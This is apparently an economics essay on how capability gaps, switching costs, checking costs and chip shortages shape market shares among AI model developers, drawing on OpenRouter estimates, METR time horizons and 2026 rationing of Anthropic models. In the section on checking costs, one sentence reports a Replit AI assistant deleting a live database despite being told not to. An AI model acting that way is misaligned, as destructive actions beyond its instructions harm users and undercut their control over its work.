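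Buyers may also disagree about which model is better. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) treats capability as several separate abilities, such as mathematics, coding and science, and allows developers to differ in how well they improve each one. Its data show more and more models close to the frontier, while developers keep different strengths and usage spreads across more of them. A single score for each model can then hide that the best model depends on the buyer.

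### The cost of switching and the limits of capacity

He and colleagues also assume that workers can change models at no cost. Suppose the rival already serves all 570,000 workers, and switching to the leader's model costs each worker the equivalent of $2,000 a year in time and testing. The better model is worth $3,000 a year more, so the leader has to charge less than $1,000 to win anyone. It would still take the whole market, but with only a third of the revenue it would earn if switching were free. If switching cost more than $3,000, the leader could win customers only by selling at a loss.

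With switching costs, a small quality lead may win no customers, but a slightly larger one can win them all if it outweighs those costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that switching costs are substantial, because many users keep paying several times the price of open-weight models. This is only indirect evidence, since those users may think the more expensive models are better, or may want a supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong. The paper says open-weight models serve that second need poorly.

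Limited capacity changes the result more. Suppose the leader has enough chips to serve only 200,000 workers and its rival has enough for 180,000. If the workers who gain most from AI get it first, both companies can sell all their capacity, the leader at $22,000 a year and the rival at $19,000, and neither gains by changing its price. The leader has 52.6% of customers, the same as its share of capacity, so its better model lets it charge $3,000 more but doesn't increase its market share.

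The leader also takes in more money, $4.4 billion compared with $1.7 billion when both companies had unlimited capacity, and the rival takes in $3.4 billion instead of nothing. A chip shortage can therefore turn a market with one seller into one with two profitable sellers, even if every buyer agrees which model is better.

Shaked and Sutton's limit on the number of firms also depends on how costs change with size. Lahmandi-Ayed proves in *Natural Oligopolies* that the limit still holds if a firm's average cost falls as it produces more. The limit can fail if average cost rises with output and very small firms have average costs close to zero. A larger AI developer spreads its training cost over more requests but may have to pay more for scarce chips, so its average cost could be lower or higher than a smaller developer's.

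### Why developers sell several models

If all workers value capability in the same way, a developer has no reason to sell more than one model, because only its best offer, measured by capability minus price, attracts customers. Training a second model would waste money. Even a second model that cost nothing to train, such as a smaller version of the flagship, wouldn't help the developer compete. He and colleagues assume that it costs as much to run as the flagship, so the flagship sold at cost is always the better offer.

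Developers don't behave this way. OpenAI and Anthropic each had two models among the top four in *DeepFinance*, and the differences in score among those four were not statistically significant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that prices also move separately in each tier of the market. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed almost no steady trend. If buyers cared only about capability and price, flagship prices should have fallen as the cheaper models improved. The comparison is imperfect because today's flagship is much better than one from two years ago.

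Lower running costs alone can't explain why a smaller model sells alongside a flagship. Suppose the flagship has a capability of 0.60 and costs 0.10 to run, while the smaller model has a capability of 0.55 and costs 0.01. If both are priced at cost, the smaller model is worth 0.54 to a worker after its price and the flagship 0.50, so workers who value capability equally would all choose the smaller one. They would all choose the flagship if running costs were equal, so only one model sells in either case. For both to sell, some buyers or some tasks must benefit more than others from the extra capability.

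He et al. suggest that the current variety of models may be temporary and that a few frontier models will eventually dominate. Their result for workers with different valuations gives a reason to doubt this, because a developer could need several models to serve such workers even if it had no surviving rivals. Shaked and Sutton found that their limit on the number of firms still holds when each firm sells several products. The number of models on sale is therefore poor evidence of how many developers will survive.

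The prices in *DeepFinance* show why one company might want to sell more than one model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.6% at $6.73 per task, while its GPT-6.1 Sol scored 54.3% at $1.17. The extra $5.56 would hardly matter to an investor considering a single $100 million deal, but it would add up to $556,000 a year for one screening 100,000 companies annually.

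## When a small capability gap decides whether a job gets done

In the examples so far, a slightly better model was worth slightly more to each buyer, and its market share jumped because buyers all made the same choice. But a small gain in capability can also make a model worth much more to each buyer, if a job has many steps and a single mistake ruins it.

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, such as the edits, commands and tests in a software project. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes only 13%.

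Now suppose a finished job is worth $100 and someone has to check each attempt, which costs $25. Not counting the price of the model, the buyer gains about $12 on average from each attempt by the 99% model and loses about $12 on average from each attempt by the 98% model. The developer of the 98% model can't sell it for this job at any price, because the buyer would lose money even if the model were free.

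| Steps in the job | Jobs finished, 99% model | Jobs finished, 98% model | Value per attempt, 99% model | Value per attempt, 98% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% | $70 | $65 |
| 50 | 60% | 36% | $36 | $11 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | $12 | −$12 |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | −$12 | −$23 |

Both models are worth buying for a five-step job, so buyers will choose the better one only if it costs no more than about $5 extra. Neither model is useful for a 200-step job. With these numbers, jobs of 69 to 137 steps are the only ones for which the 99% model has no competitor.

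A jump like this for each job therefore doesn't give the leader the whole market. If buyers have equal numbers of jobs of every length from 1 to 200 steps, the weaker model can compete for about half of the jobs the leader can do. The leader's advantage is larger when measured in tokens, because longer jobs use more of them. The jobs only the leader can do contain three quarters of the steps in all the jobs worth giving to either model.

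Users care about how much work it takes to check an AI's output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking for errors.

### O-ring production

Economists call work of this kind O-ring production, after *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. Leaving capital aside, Kremer's formula for a firm's expected output is

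y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

Here n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake, and each q is the average share of the product's value that a worker preserves in a given task. Because the q's multiply, small differences in skill compound. In a ten-task process, workers who are 1% better at every task produce over 10% more.

The formula also implies that a better worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are good. Suppose a company uses AI for one task in making a product worth $1 million, and a better model would raise the success rate on that task from 98% to 99%. The better model is worth an extra $9,000 if the company's staff get everything else right 90% of the time, but only $5,000 if they do so half the time. The most careful companies should therefore pay the most for a slightly better model.

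In Kremer's O-ring model, less skilled workers still find jobs, mostly alongside each other, because highly skilled workers are scarce. But an AI developer with enough chips can use copies of its best model for every step of every job. O-ring production should therefore concentrate sales more in AI than in cooking or bricklaying.

Compounding mistakes lower the weaker model's value, but the cost of checking makes it negative. If checking were free, the 98% model would still be worth $13 per attempt on the 100-step job, compared with $37 for the 99% model. The weaker model's developer could then sell it by charging at least $23 less per attempt than its competitor.

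### Retries, recovery and checks along the way

The 100-step example assumes that errors are independent, that a model is equally reliable at every step, and that nobody repairs a mistake or tries again. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to derive the longest job that a model with step accuracy p can finish with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

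A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. At 98% accuracy, the job can be only about 34 steps long for the same chance of success. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job a model can do.

If each attempt costs $25 to check, retrying the whole job is worthwhile with the 99% model but not with the 98% model. The 98% model needs 7.5 attempts on average, so the buyer would spend $189 on checking to get a job worth $100. The 99% model needs 2.7 attempts, which cost $68 to check. If an automatic test cuts the cost of a check to $5, the totals fall to $38 and $14, and both models are worth using.

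Checking partway through can help even more. Kremer considered production in stages, where workers catch a faulty item before anyone puts more work into it. Rembrandt's assistants might prepare a canvas and paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Suppose the buyer splits the 100-step job into five stages, checks each for $5 and has the model redo any stage that fails. The expected cost of checking is then $31 with the 99% model and $37 with the 98% model. The weaker model is worth only about $7 less per finished job, so a modest discount would be enough to sell it. This works only if mistakes show up at the end of the stage in which they occur, but a flaw in a program's design may not appear until the whole program runs.

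Models can also correct themselves. If each model fixes half of its own mistakes, the better one finishes 61% of the 100-step jobs and the other finishes 37%, so both are worth using. The jump then moves to longer jobs, of 138 to 276 steps, which only the better model can do profitably.

A model's errors are often not independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, giving it three attempts at every task would raise the share of tasks where it succeeds at least once from 50% to about 63%. If it had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task, that share would rise to about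 88%.

Consistent failure matters less if the buyer can predict it. If the 98% model could reliably identify the 13% of jobs it had done correctly, the buyer would check only those and gain $75 on each. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat predictability as part of reliability, separate from how often a model succeeds.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long job. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Models were also more likely to make errors when the researchers had planted errors in their earlier answers.

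Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Newer models have replaced both, but the result shows how much models can differ on long jobs made up of very easy steps.

### How reliability falls with task length

An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line. METR summarises how well an agent does this with its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the agent is predicted to complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert.

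A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures showing that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. Leaving aside the price of the model, a buyer breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of checking divided by the value of a finished job. If checking costs half as much as the job is worth, GPT-5 is worth using for tasks of up to about two hours. If checking costs 80% as much, the limit is 25 minutes.

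In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord argued that METR's data fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under that model, GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls as a task continues.

The jump is smaller if the failure rate falls as a job goes on. If the two models in the example kept their 50% horizons of 69 and 34 steps but their failure rates fell in the way Ord describes, they would finish about 42% and 27% of the 100-step jobs, so the weaker model would just cover the cost of checking. On the five-step job, both would do worse than with a constant rate, finishing about 87% and 80%.

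It's hard to say where the jump lies for buyers who need near-perfect work. Ord compares two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, and one gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the other.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as the time humans need for a task rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A small improvement could therefore let a model do many 2-to-30-minute tasks that it previously failed, whereas extending the length of task it can do from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more progress.

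A higher test score may not bring a matching gain in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability over 24 months of releases, and that the leading developers' models were similarly reliable. This may be partly because the researchers measured reliability separately from success. Their score for consistent outcomes is highest for a model that always succeeds or always fails, so a model can finish many more jobs without scoring better on it. But if the leading models really are equally reliable, a buyer whose main cost is unexpected failures has little reason to pay extra for the most accurate one.

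### Why a checking cost favours the better model

The cost of checking a model's work can also help the better model when both models are good enough to use. Suppose the better model costs $10 per attempt and the weaker one $5, and checking either one's work costs $20. The buyer pays $30 with the better model and $25 with the weaker one, so the better model costs 20% more instead of twice as much. This is the Alchian-Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to two products makes the more expensive one relatively cheaper.

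When checking each attempt costs $20, the better model still costs $5 more per attempt, but choosing it means giving up fewer attempts. With free checking, $300 buys 30 attempts by the better model or 60 by the weaker one. With $20 checking, it buys 10 or 12. Suppose the better model succeeds 60% of the time and the weaker one 40%. The weaker model is then cheaper per finished job when checking is free, at $12.50 compared with $16.67, but the better model is cheaper when checking costs $20, at $50 compared with $62.50.

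In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the effect to AI in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, with computing power rather than checking as the added cost. He suggested that if chips became more expensive, buyers would accept higher profit margins on slightly better models, since they would be paying a lot for computing anyway.

The guest, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, agreed and gave an example in which a chip can generate one million tokens an hour with Claude Opus or two million with the weaker Claude Sonnet. If the price of an hour on the chip rose from $2 to $3, the computing cost per million tokens would rise from $2 to $3 for Opus and from $1 to $1.50 for Sonnet. Opus would still cost twice as much, so the example doesn't show the effect. More expensive chips favour the better model in this way only if they add about the same amount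 to the price of both.

Checking fits the theory better, because a reviewer may need about as long to read either model's work. If the weaker model's mistakes take extra time to sort out, the better model's advantage grows. Undetected mistakes can do even more harm. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to.

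### Agent traffic after new releases

Programming is a good place to look for jumps in demand, because the jobs are often long and Zhang and colleagues found demand most sensitive to capability there. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Agent traffic overtook human-driven traffic in early February, after the launches of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and has since grown 37-fold, while human-driven traffic has grown fivefold. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest in these claims.

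The timing fits METR's measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they affected the doubling rate much less.

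Many buyers may have found at about the same time that agents had become good enough for their work. But Menlo's figures cover agents using any model on OpenRouter, so they don't show how much of the increase went to Opus 4.5. They also count tokens, and an agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens without finishing more jobs. A price cut or a new agent program could have raised traffic too.

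Other developers' releases make it even harder to isolate the effect of one model. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's share of revenue on OpenRouter typically fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival's release, and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without one. A before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence of what any single launch caused.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decline shows more clearly how quickly buyers can move. In early 2025, the model had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. Four weeks after Anthropic released a successor, the older model had only about a quarter of that share, although its price hadn't changed. Competitors released comparable models in the same weeks, but customers who switched to the successor stayed with Anthropic, so the episode is better evidence of how fast buyers upgrade than of how fast they change developers.

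### Jobs that many models can do

The opposing argument is that once a model does a job reliably, further capability is worth almost nothing to people who need that job done. On jobs with 100 steps, halving a model's error rate from 2% to 1% per step lets it finish 23 more jobs out of every 100. Halving it from 0.02% to 0.01% lets it finish only one more. For a five-step job worth $100, the second improvement is worth about 5 cents.

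If this happens to most jobs, buyers will choose mainly on price. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares models to steel reinforcing bars and points to cheaper models with nearly the same scores. It cites a Stanford report that found the gap between open and proprietary models on a public ranking site shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year. *Unit economics vs. the singularity* predicts that developers will one day compete on price instead of capability. The relevant price is the cost of a whole task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used.

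Models with similar scores on short tests can differ greatly on long jobs, as the 99% and 98% models do. Buyers may also respond to better models by giving them longer jobs, so they could still pay for more capability even after every older job has become easy. The growth of agent traffic is consistent with this, although some of that traffic may come from simple jobs that a cheap model could do.

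Translation may be a job that many models already do well enough. Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models lost share quickly in programming as they aged but didn't lose any in translation. They caution that translation customers keep adopting a new model for most of its first year, which could hide a later decline.

There are also jobs that no model yet does well enough. In its latest tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. A small lead among today's models makes no difference to a buyer who wants such an evaluation, but the first model to produce useful ones could take all of that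 business until a rival catches up.

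## How strongly market share responds to capability in practice

The market-share formula works for any value of θ, but the argument about AI depends on how large θ is. θ is larger when buyers agree more closely about which model is best for them.

### From individual choices to market shares

Suppose several models cost the same and each buyer picks the one with the highest value of

ln k_i + ε_ij / θ

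Buyer j's value for model i combines the model's capability, which is the same for all buyers, with a match term, ε, specific to that buyer and model. A buyer may like a model's writing style, have software that already works with it, or have happened to get good results when testing it. If the match terms are independent random draws from a type I extreme value distribution, the share of buyers who choose model i is exactly k_i^θ / Σ k_m^θ.

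The draws have a fixed standard deviation of about 1.28, so the match terms have a standard deviation of 1.28/θ. In the earlier case, the leader is at 100 and the rival is at 90, a gap of 0.105 in logarithms. When θ is 1, the standard deviation of the match terms is about 12 times the gap, so most choices depend mainly on the match terms. When θ is 20, it is smaller than the gap, and most buyers choose the leader.

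Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula from the profits of application builders. In their analysis, a builder's profit is proportional to the capability of the AI model it uses and falls as the price per token rises. The builder's size cancels out of the comparison, so large and small builders choose the same way.

A preliminary study, Caoui (2025), provides some evidence on what match terms consist of. Consumers in the study compared randomly paired answers, and the quality they perceived closely followed benchmark results. Their tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone, length and formatting.

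The limit-pricing result of He and colleagues is the extreme case with no match terms. In the earlier example, every worker valued the leader's model at $3,000 a year more than the rival's. We can extend that example by giving each worker a match term, in dollars, for each model. We assume that everyone buys one of the two models and that each developer sets its most profitable price.

| Standard deviation of match terms | Leader's share | Leader's price above cost | Rival's price above cost |
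|---|---|---|---|
| $3,850 | 58% | $7,170 | $5,160 |
| $385 | 89% | $2,710 | $340 |
| $38 | 99% | $2,890 | $30 |
| None | 100% | Just under $3,000 | 0 |

When the match terms are large, both developers have customers who strongly prefer their model, so both can charge a lot. The leader would have 73% of the market if prices were equal, but it makes more money by charging about $2,000 more than its rival, which reduces its share to 58%. As the match terms shrink, the leader's share approaches 100% and its price approaches the limit price.

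### Estimates from OpenRouter

Zhang and colleagues estimated θ from 11,004 observations of sales on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026, each covering one paid version of a model in one week. To measure capability, they combined 40 sets of benchmark results into a scale whose unit is one standard deviation across models with a price. They compared the versions' shares of tokens, controlling for price, speed, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether it was open-weight or built to reason at length. They also controlled for lasting differences between developers, so that they wouldn't attribute a brand's popularity to the capability of its models.

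The paper's main estimate of θ is 2.74 per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.37. A version one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise identical one would therefore sell about 15 times as many tokens. The table applies this estimate to two models at equal prices. Its second column uses the paper's figure for progress at the frontier, 1.03 standard deviations a year.

| Lead in standard deviations | Time the frontier takes to advance that far | Leader's share | Leader's share across the 95% interval for θ |
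|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 weeks | 57% | 55–59% |
| 0.25 | 3 months | 66% | 62–70% |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 80% | 73–85% |
| 1 | 12 months | 94% | 88–97% |

These figures contradict the strongest form of the claim, in which any lead wins every customer. A model five weeks ahead wins only 57% of sales, even on a platform where switching is easy. The milder winner-take-most claim fits the figures better, since a six-month lead wins 80% of sales against a single rival. But against four rivals, all six months behind, the leader would win only half. In practice, frontier versions compete with hundreds of others, and the average frontier version held about 1.6% of the platform's tokens in its first year.

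A lower price can make up for a small lag in capability. Zhang and colleagues put the coefficient on the logarithm of price at 0.69. At that value, a model 0.25 standard deviations behind the leader would have to cost 63% less to sell as many tokens. Buyers may well be more sensitive to price. With a coefficient of 1.87, which the paper derives from developers' profit margins, a 31% discount would be enough.

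θ may also have fallen. It was 3.19 before May 2025 and 2.56 afterwards, when more of the traffic went to a few frontier versions with similar capability. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a real change in the market. The earlier estimate has a standard error of 0.68, however, so the drop could easily be chance.

### Differences between uses

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and Zhang and colleagues estimated θ separately for each. The last column of the table again assumes two models at equal prices.

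| Use | Share of classified tokens | θ (standard error) | Leader's share with a lead of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 3.03 (0.46) | 68% |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 2.23 (0.47) | 64% |
| Finance | 2.5% | 2.20 (0.39) | 63% |
| Academia | 1.2% | 2.07 (0.43) | 63% |
| Technology | 21.7% | 2.06 (0.44) | 63% |
| Translation | 0.9% | 1.83 (0.46) | 61% |
| Marketing and search optimisation | 0.3% | 1.82 (0.46) | 61% |
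| Science | 10.3% | 1.73 (0.48) | 61% |
| Marketing (other) | 0.8% | 1.67 (0.43) | 60% |
| Health | 0.8% | 1.59 (0.43) | 60% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 1.51 (0.42) | 59% |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.54 (0.46) | 53% |

Programming has the highest θ, which fits the earlier argument about long jobs. Trivia has the lowest, and its θ might be zero. The ten uses in between are too close together to rank confidently. Role-play is perhaps surprisingly high among them, since personal taste ought to matter more there than in finance or law.

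These estimates cover April 2024 to May 2025, when OpenRouter's tables listed every model in each use. Extending the data to October 2026 lowers θ to 1.93 in programming, 0.62 in role-play and 0.22 in translation. But most of the later tables list only the 50 most popular models in each use. A weak model appears only if it is popular for some other reason, so capability looks less important than it is. The older estimates are therefore more reliable, but they describe a market that has since changed a great deal.

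On average across the twelve uses, the older estimates also correctly predict how fast versions lose share as rivals improve. This is probably the best evidence that the estimates are about the right size.

### Problems with the estimates

The weakest part of the analysis is how market share responds to price. Developers don't set prices at random, and a model that costs more may be better in ways that benchmarks don't measure. To separate the effect of price from the effect of quality, economists look for an instrument, which is something that changes prices without changing how good the products are.

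Zhang and colleagues tried two instruments, and neither worked. The first was the release of cheap models by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, which might have forced its rivals to cut prices, but their list prices barely moved. When the researchers repeated the calculation for 26 eight-week periods, they got much the same answer each time, so they were measuring the ordinary relationship between price and sales rather than the effect of the release. The second instrument was the cost of hosting models of similar size. It helped explain why some models cost more than others, but not why the price of any one model changed.

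The resulting price response is also hard to reconcile with how companies set prices. For a typical version, the estimated own-price elasticity is about −0.7, so a 1% higher price reduces sales by about 0.7%. A developer that raised its price by 10% would sell about 6% fewer tokens but take in 3% more revenue, and it would spend less on computing. It could keep raising its price and earning more. Developers may be holding prices down to win customers for later, but more likely the estimate is too close to zero.

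Other estimates vary widely:

- Demirer and colleagues found short-run elasticities slightly above one in size.
- Lisk (2026), an honours thesis that also uses OpenRouter data, got −0.78 or −1.10 depending on the assumed size of the market.
- Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Their comparison doesn't hold capability constant, and better models usually cost more.

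Errors in the estimated price response carry over to θ. If better models cost more and the analysis understates how much buyers dislike high prices, it will tend to understate how much they value capability as well. Another error probably makes θ too high. Models with high test scores may also be more reliable or better at using tools, in which case θ includes the effect of those qualities. When Zhang and colleagues measured capability only with tests of agents' work, θ fell by 30%, which they attribute to the noise in a measure built from fewer tests.

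The formula treats every model as equally distinct. Suppose the leader is 0.25 standard deviations ahead and has 66% of sales, and someone releases an exact copy of the weaker model. The formula gives the copy its own match terms, as if it were a new product, so the leader's share drops to 50%. In reality, the copy would mostly take customers from the model it copied. Zhang and colleagues tested whether new versions take more share from versions of similar capability and found no sign of it, but the test was imprecise.

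OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than most. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that the platform has just under 1% of the inference market. Suppose half of all customers elsewhere cannot switch and are split evenly between two developers, while the other half behave like OpenRouter's. A lead of 0.25 would then give the leader 58% of the market instead of 66%, and the θ that fits the whole market would be about 1.3 instead of 2.74.

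### Capability has no natural unit

The estimate of 2.74 for θ is the response to one standard deviation of capability, and nobody can say whether that is a large or a small amount. If the unit were 0.36 standard deviations, θ would be about 1, with no change in buyers' behaviour. So although 2.74 is higher than the exponent of 1 for machines or 1.3 to 1.7 for flights, it doesn't show that buyers respond more sharply to capability.

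Zhang and colleagues also used a composite index from Artificial Analysis, linked across its revisions. On this index, θ is 3.00 per log point, so it is an exponent on the score itself. A model that scores 10% higher than its only rival would have 57% of sales, compared with 52.4% for a firm with 10% more machines. The comparison assumes that a 10% higher score means 10% more capability.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure supports that assumption. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better. A score of 60% on a mathematics test doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics than a person who scores 40%. Lewis also notes that GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale.

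Some measures do have a true zero, but even on these, θ depends on how carefully buyers compare models. Ratings from head-to-head comparisons, for example, can be converted into a measure of strength on which doubling a model's strength doubles its odds of winning. In the November 2024 comparison, OpenAI's model had a 55.3% chance of giving the better answer. If every buyer looked at one pair of answers and chose the winner, OpenAI would get 55.3% of buyers, and θ would be 1. If every buyer looked at 101 pairs and chose the model that won more of them, OpenAI would get about 86%, and θ would be about 8.5.

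METR's time horizon also has a natural unit, time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and found that each extra unit went with a time horizon about 40 times as long. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale, or 0.69 after April 2024. If a year's rise represents the same progress as 1.03 standard deviations on the other scale, one standard deviation multiplies the time horizon by roughly 7 to 12. One standard deviation also multiplies sales by about 15, so the exponent on time horizon is only 1.1 to 1.4.

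That is close to proportional, and similar to the figures for airlines. But time horizon isn't obviously a better measure of capability than a test index. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

### From compute to market share

One way around this problem is to measure what developers put into a model instead of how good the model is. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has a natural zero, and doubling it has a clear meaning. Increasing it is also closer to a manufacturer buying more machines.

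Suppose ten times as much compute makes a model 0.5 standard deviations better. With θ at 2.74, that multiplies its sales by e^(0.5 × 2.74), or about 3.9. Since 10^0.6 is about 4, sales would grow roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.6.

Published estimates suggest that capability increases slightly more with compute than this. Ho and colleagues compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, each trained with a single recipe, and found that ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on their scale. If we convert between scales using the same rates of frontier progress, that is 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, which gives an exponent on compute of about 0.7 to 0.9. The table compares the results for two firms when one has 10% more than the other.

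| What the leader has 10% more of | Exponent | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the composite test index | 3.0 | 57.1% |
| Flights on a route | 1.3–1.7 | 53.1–54.0% |
| Time horizon | 1.1–1.4 | 52.6–53.3% |
| Machines, all in use | 1 | 52.4% |
| Training compute | 0.7–0.9 | 51.6–52.1% |

So the claim can be true of capability but false of spending. A developer with a slightly higher test score gets much more than a proportional share of the market, but one that spends slightly more on compute seems to get less than a proportional share, because a small lead in capability requires a large increase in compute. With an exponent of 0.8, a developer would need about four times its rival's compute to win three quarters of sales, while a manufacturer would need only three times its rival's machines.

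But the compute exponent is uncertain. The three Llama families gave different results, and using the lowest and highest widens the range to about 0.5 to 1.0. If θ is also at the top of its 95% interval, the exponent could be as high as 1.3. The Llama models are also old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. As a second check, Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with Epoch AI's index, which uses the same method as Ho and colleagues. The same conversion then gives a lower figure of 0.6 to 0.7.

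The exponent might also change as models grow. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, measure progress by how well a model predicts text. In the relationship they use, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable error, so each increase reduces error by less than the one before. If buyers cared about the size of that error, large spenders would eventually gain almost no share from spending more. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, by contrast, each tenfold increase adds about the same amount, and the exponent stays constant. The predicted effect of more compute on market share therefore still depends on the choice of capability scale.

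Developers can also get ahead by using their compute better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and concluded that higher training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. But efficiency varied widely, even among models from the same developer. Those at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to perform equally well. Much of that variation is among smaller models, but even at the frontier, a method that made compute twice as effective would help as much as doubling the compute. With an exponent of 0.8, it would raise a developer's share against an equal rival from 50% to 64%, without any extra spending on compute.

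## Why weaker models keep customers

At the main estimate of θ from OpenRouter, a model about three months behind its only rival still gets a third of sales when prices are equal. Some of those customers may prefer the weaker model, but others may use it because the leader lacks the capacity to serve them.

### When the leader runs out of chips

If the leader has enough chips for only 60% of demand, the other 40% goes to competitors, as it would in a market for factory goods. The leader can then charge more for a better model, but it can't serve more customers. If it sells 60 million tokens at $10 per million while its rivals sell 40 million at $4, it has 60% of tokens but 79% of revenue.

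There is little evidence of a chip shortage in 2025. Google capped requests to an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about ten days before the full launch, but developers may cap a trial version for other reasons. Demirer and colleagues found that companies hosting open-weight models tended to run slower when they had more traffic, as they would in a shortage, but the relationship was weak in their preferred analysis.

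The evidence from 2026 is stronger. In June, *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the usage caps on one of Anthropic's subscriptions. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described bitter rivals forming alliances in October to get computing power.

Anthropic also rationed Claude Fable 5, its best model that summer. At first, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic planned to charge by the token instead from July 7, but postponed the change twice. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic wanted a better idea of demand and of its computing capacity before committing to a low price for subscribers.

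On July 20, customers on the more expensive plans kept Fable 5 for up to half of their allowance. But The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that the allowance itself shrank by a third when a temporary increase ended. Customers on cheaper plans got a single $100 credit and then had to pay by the token. Noqta gave the price as $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million generated. According to Tech2, Anthropic explained that demand had been hard to predict and that it was still securing more capacity.

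Competition limited how far the rationing could go. Willison argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made it untenable to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions altogether, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. A developer short of chips can lose customers by making its subscription look like poor value, as well as by turning them away.

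Some people who use weaker models are still customers of the company that makes the best one, because rationing can move them to another of its models rather than to a rival. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says that subscribers who reach their Fable limit can switch to another Claude model within the same plan.

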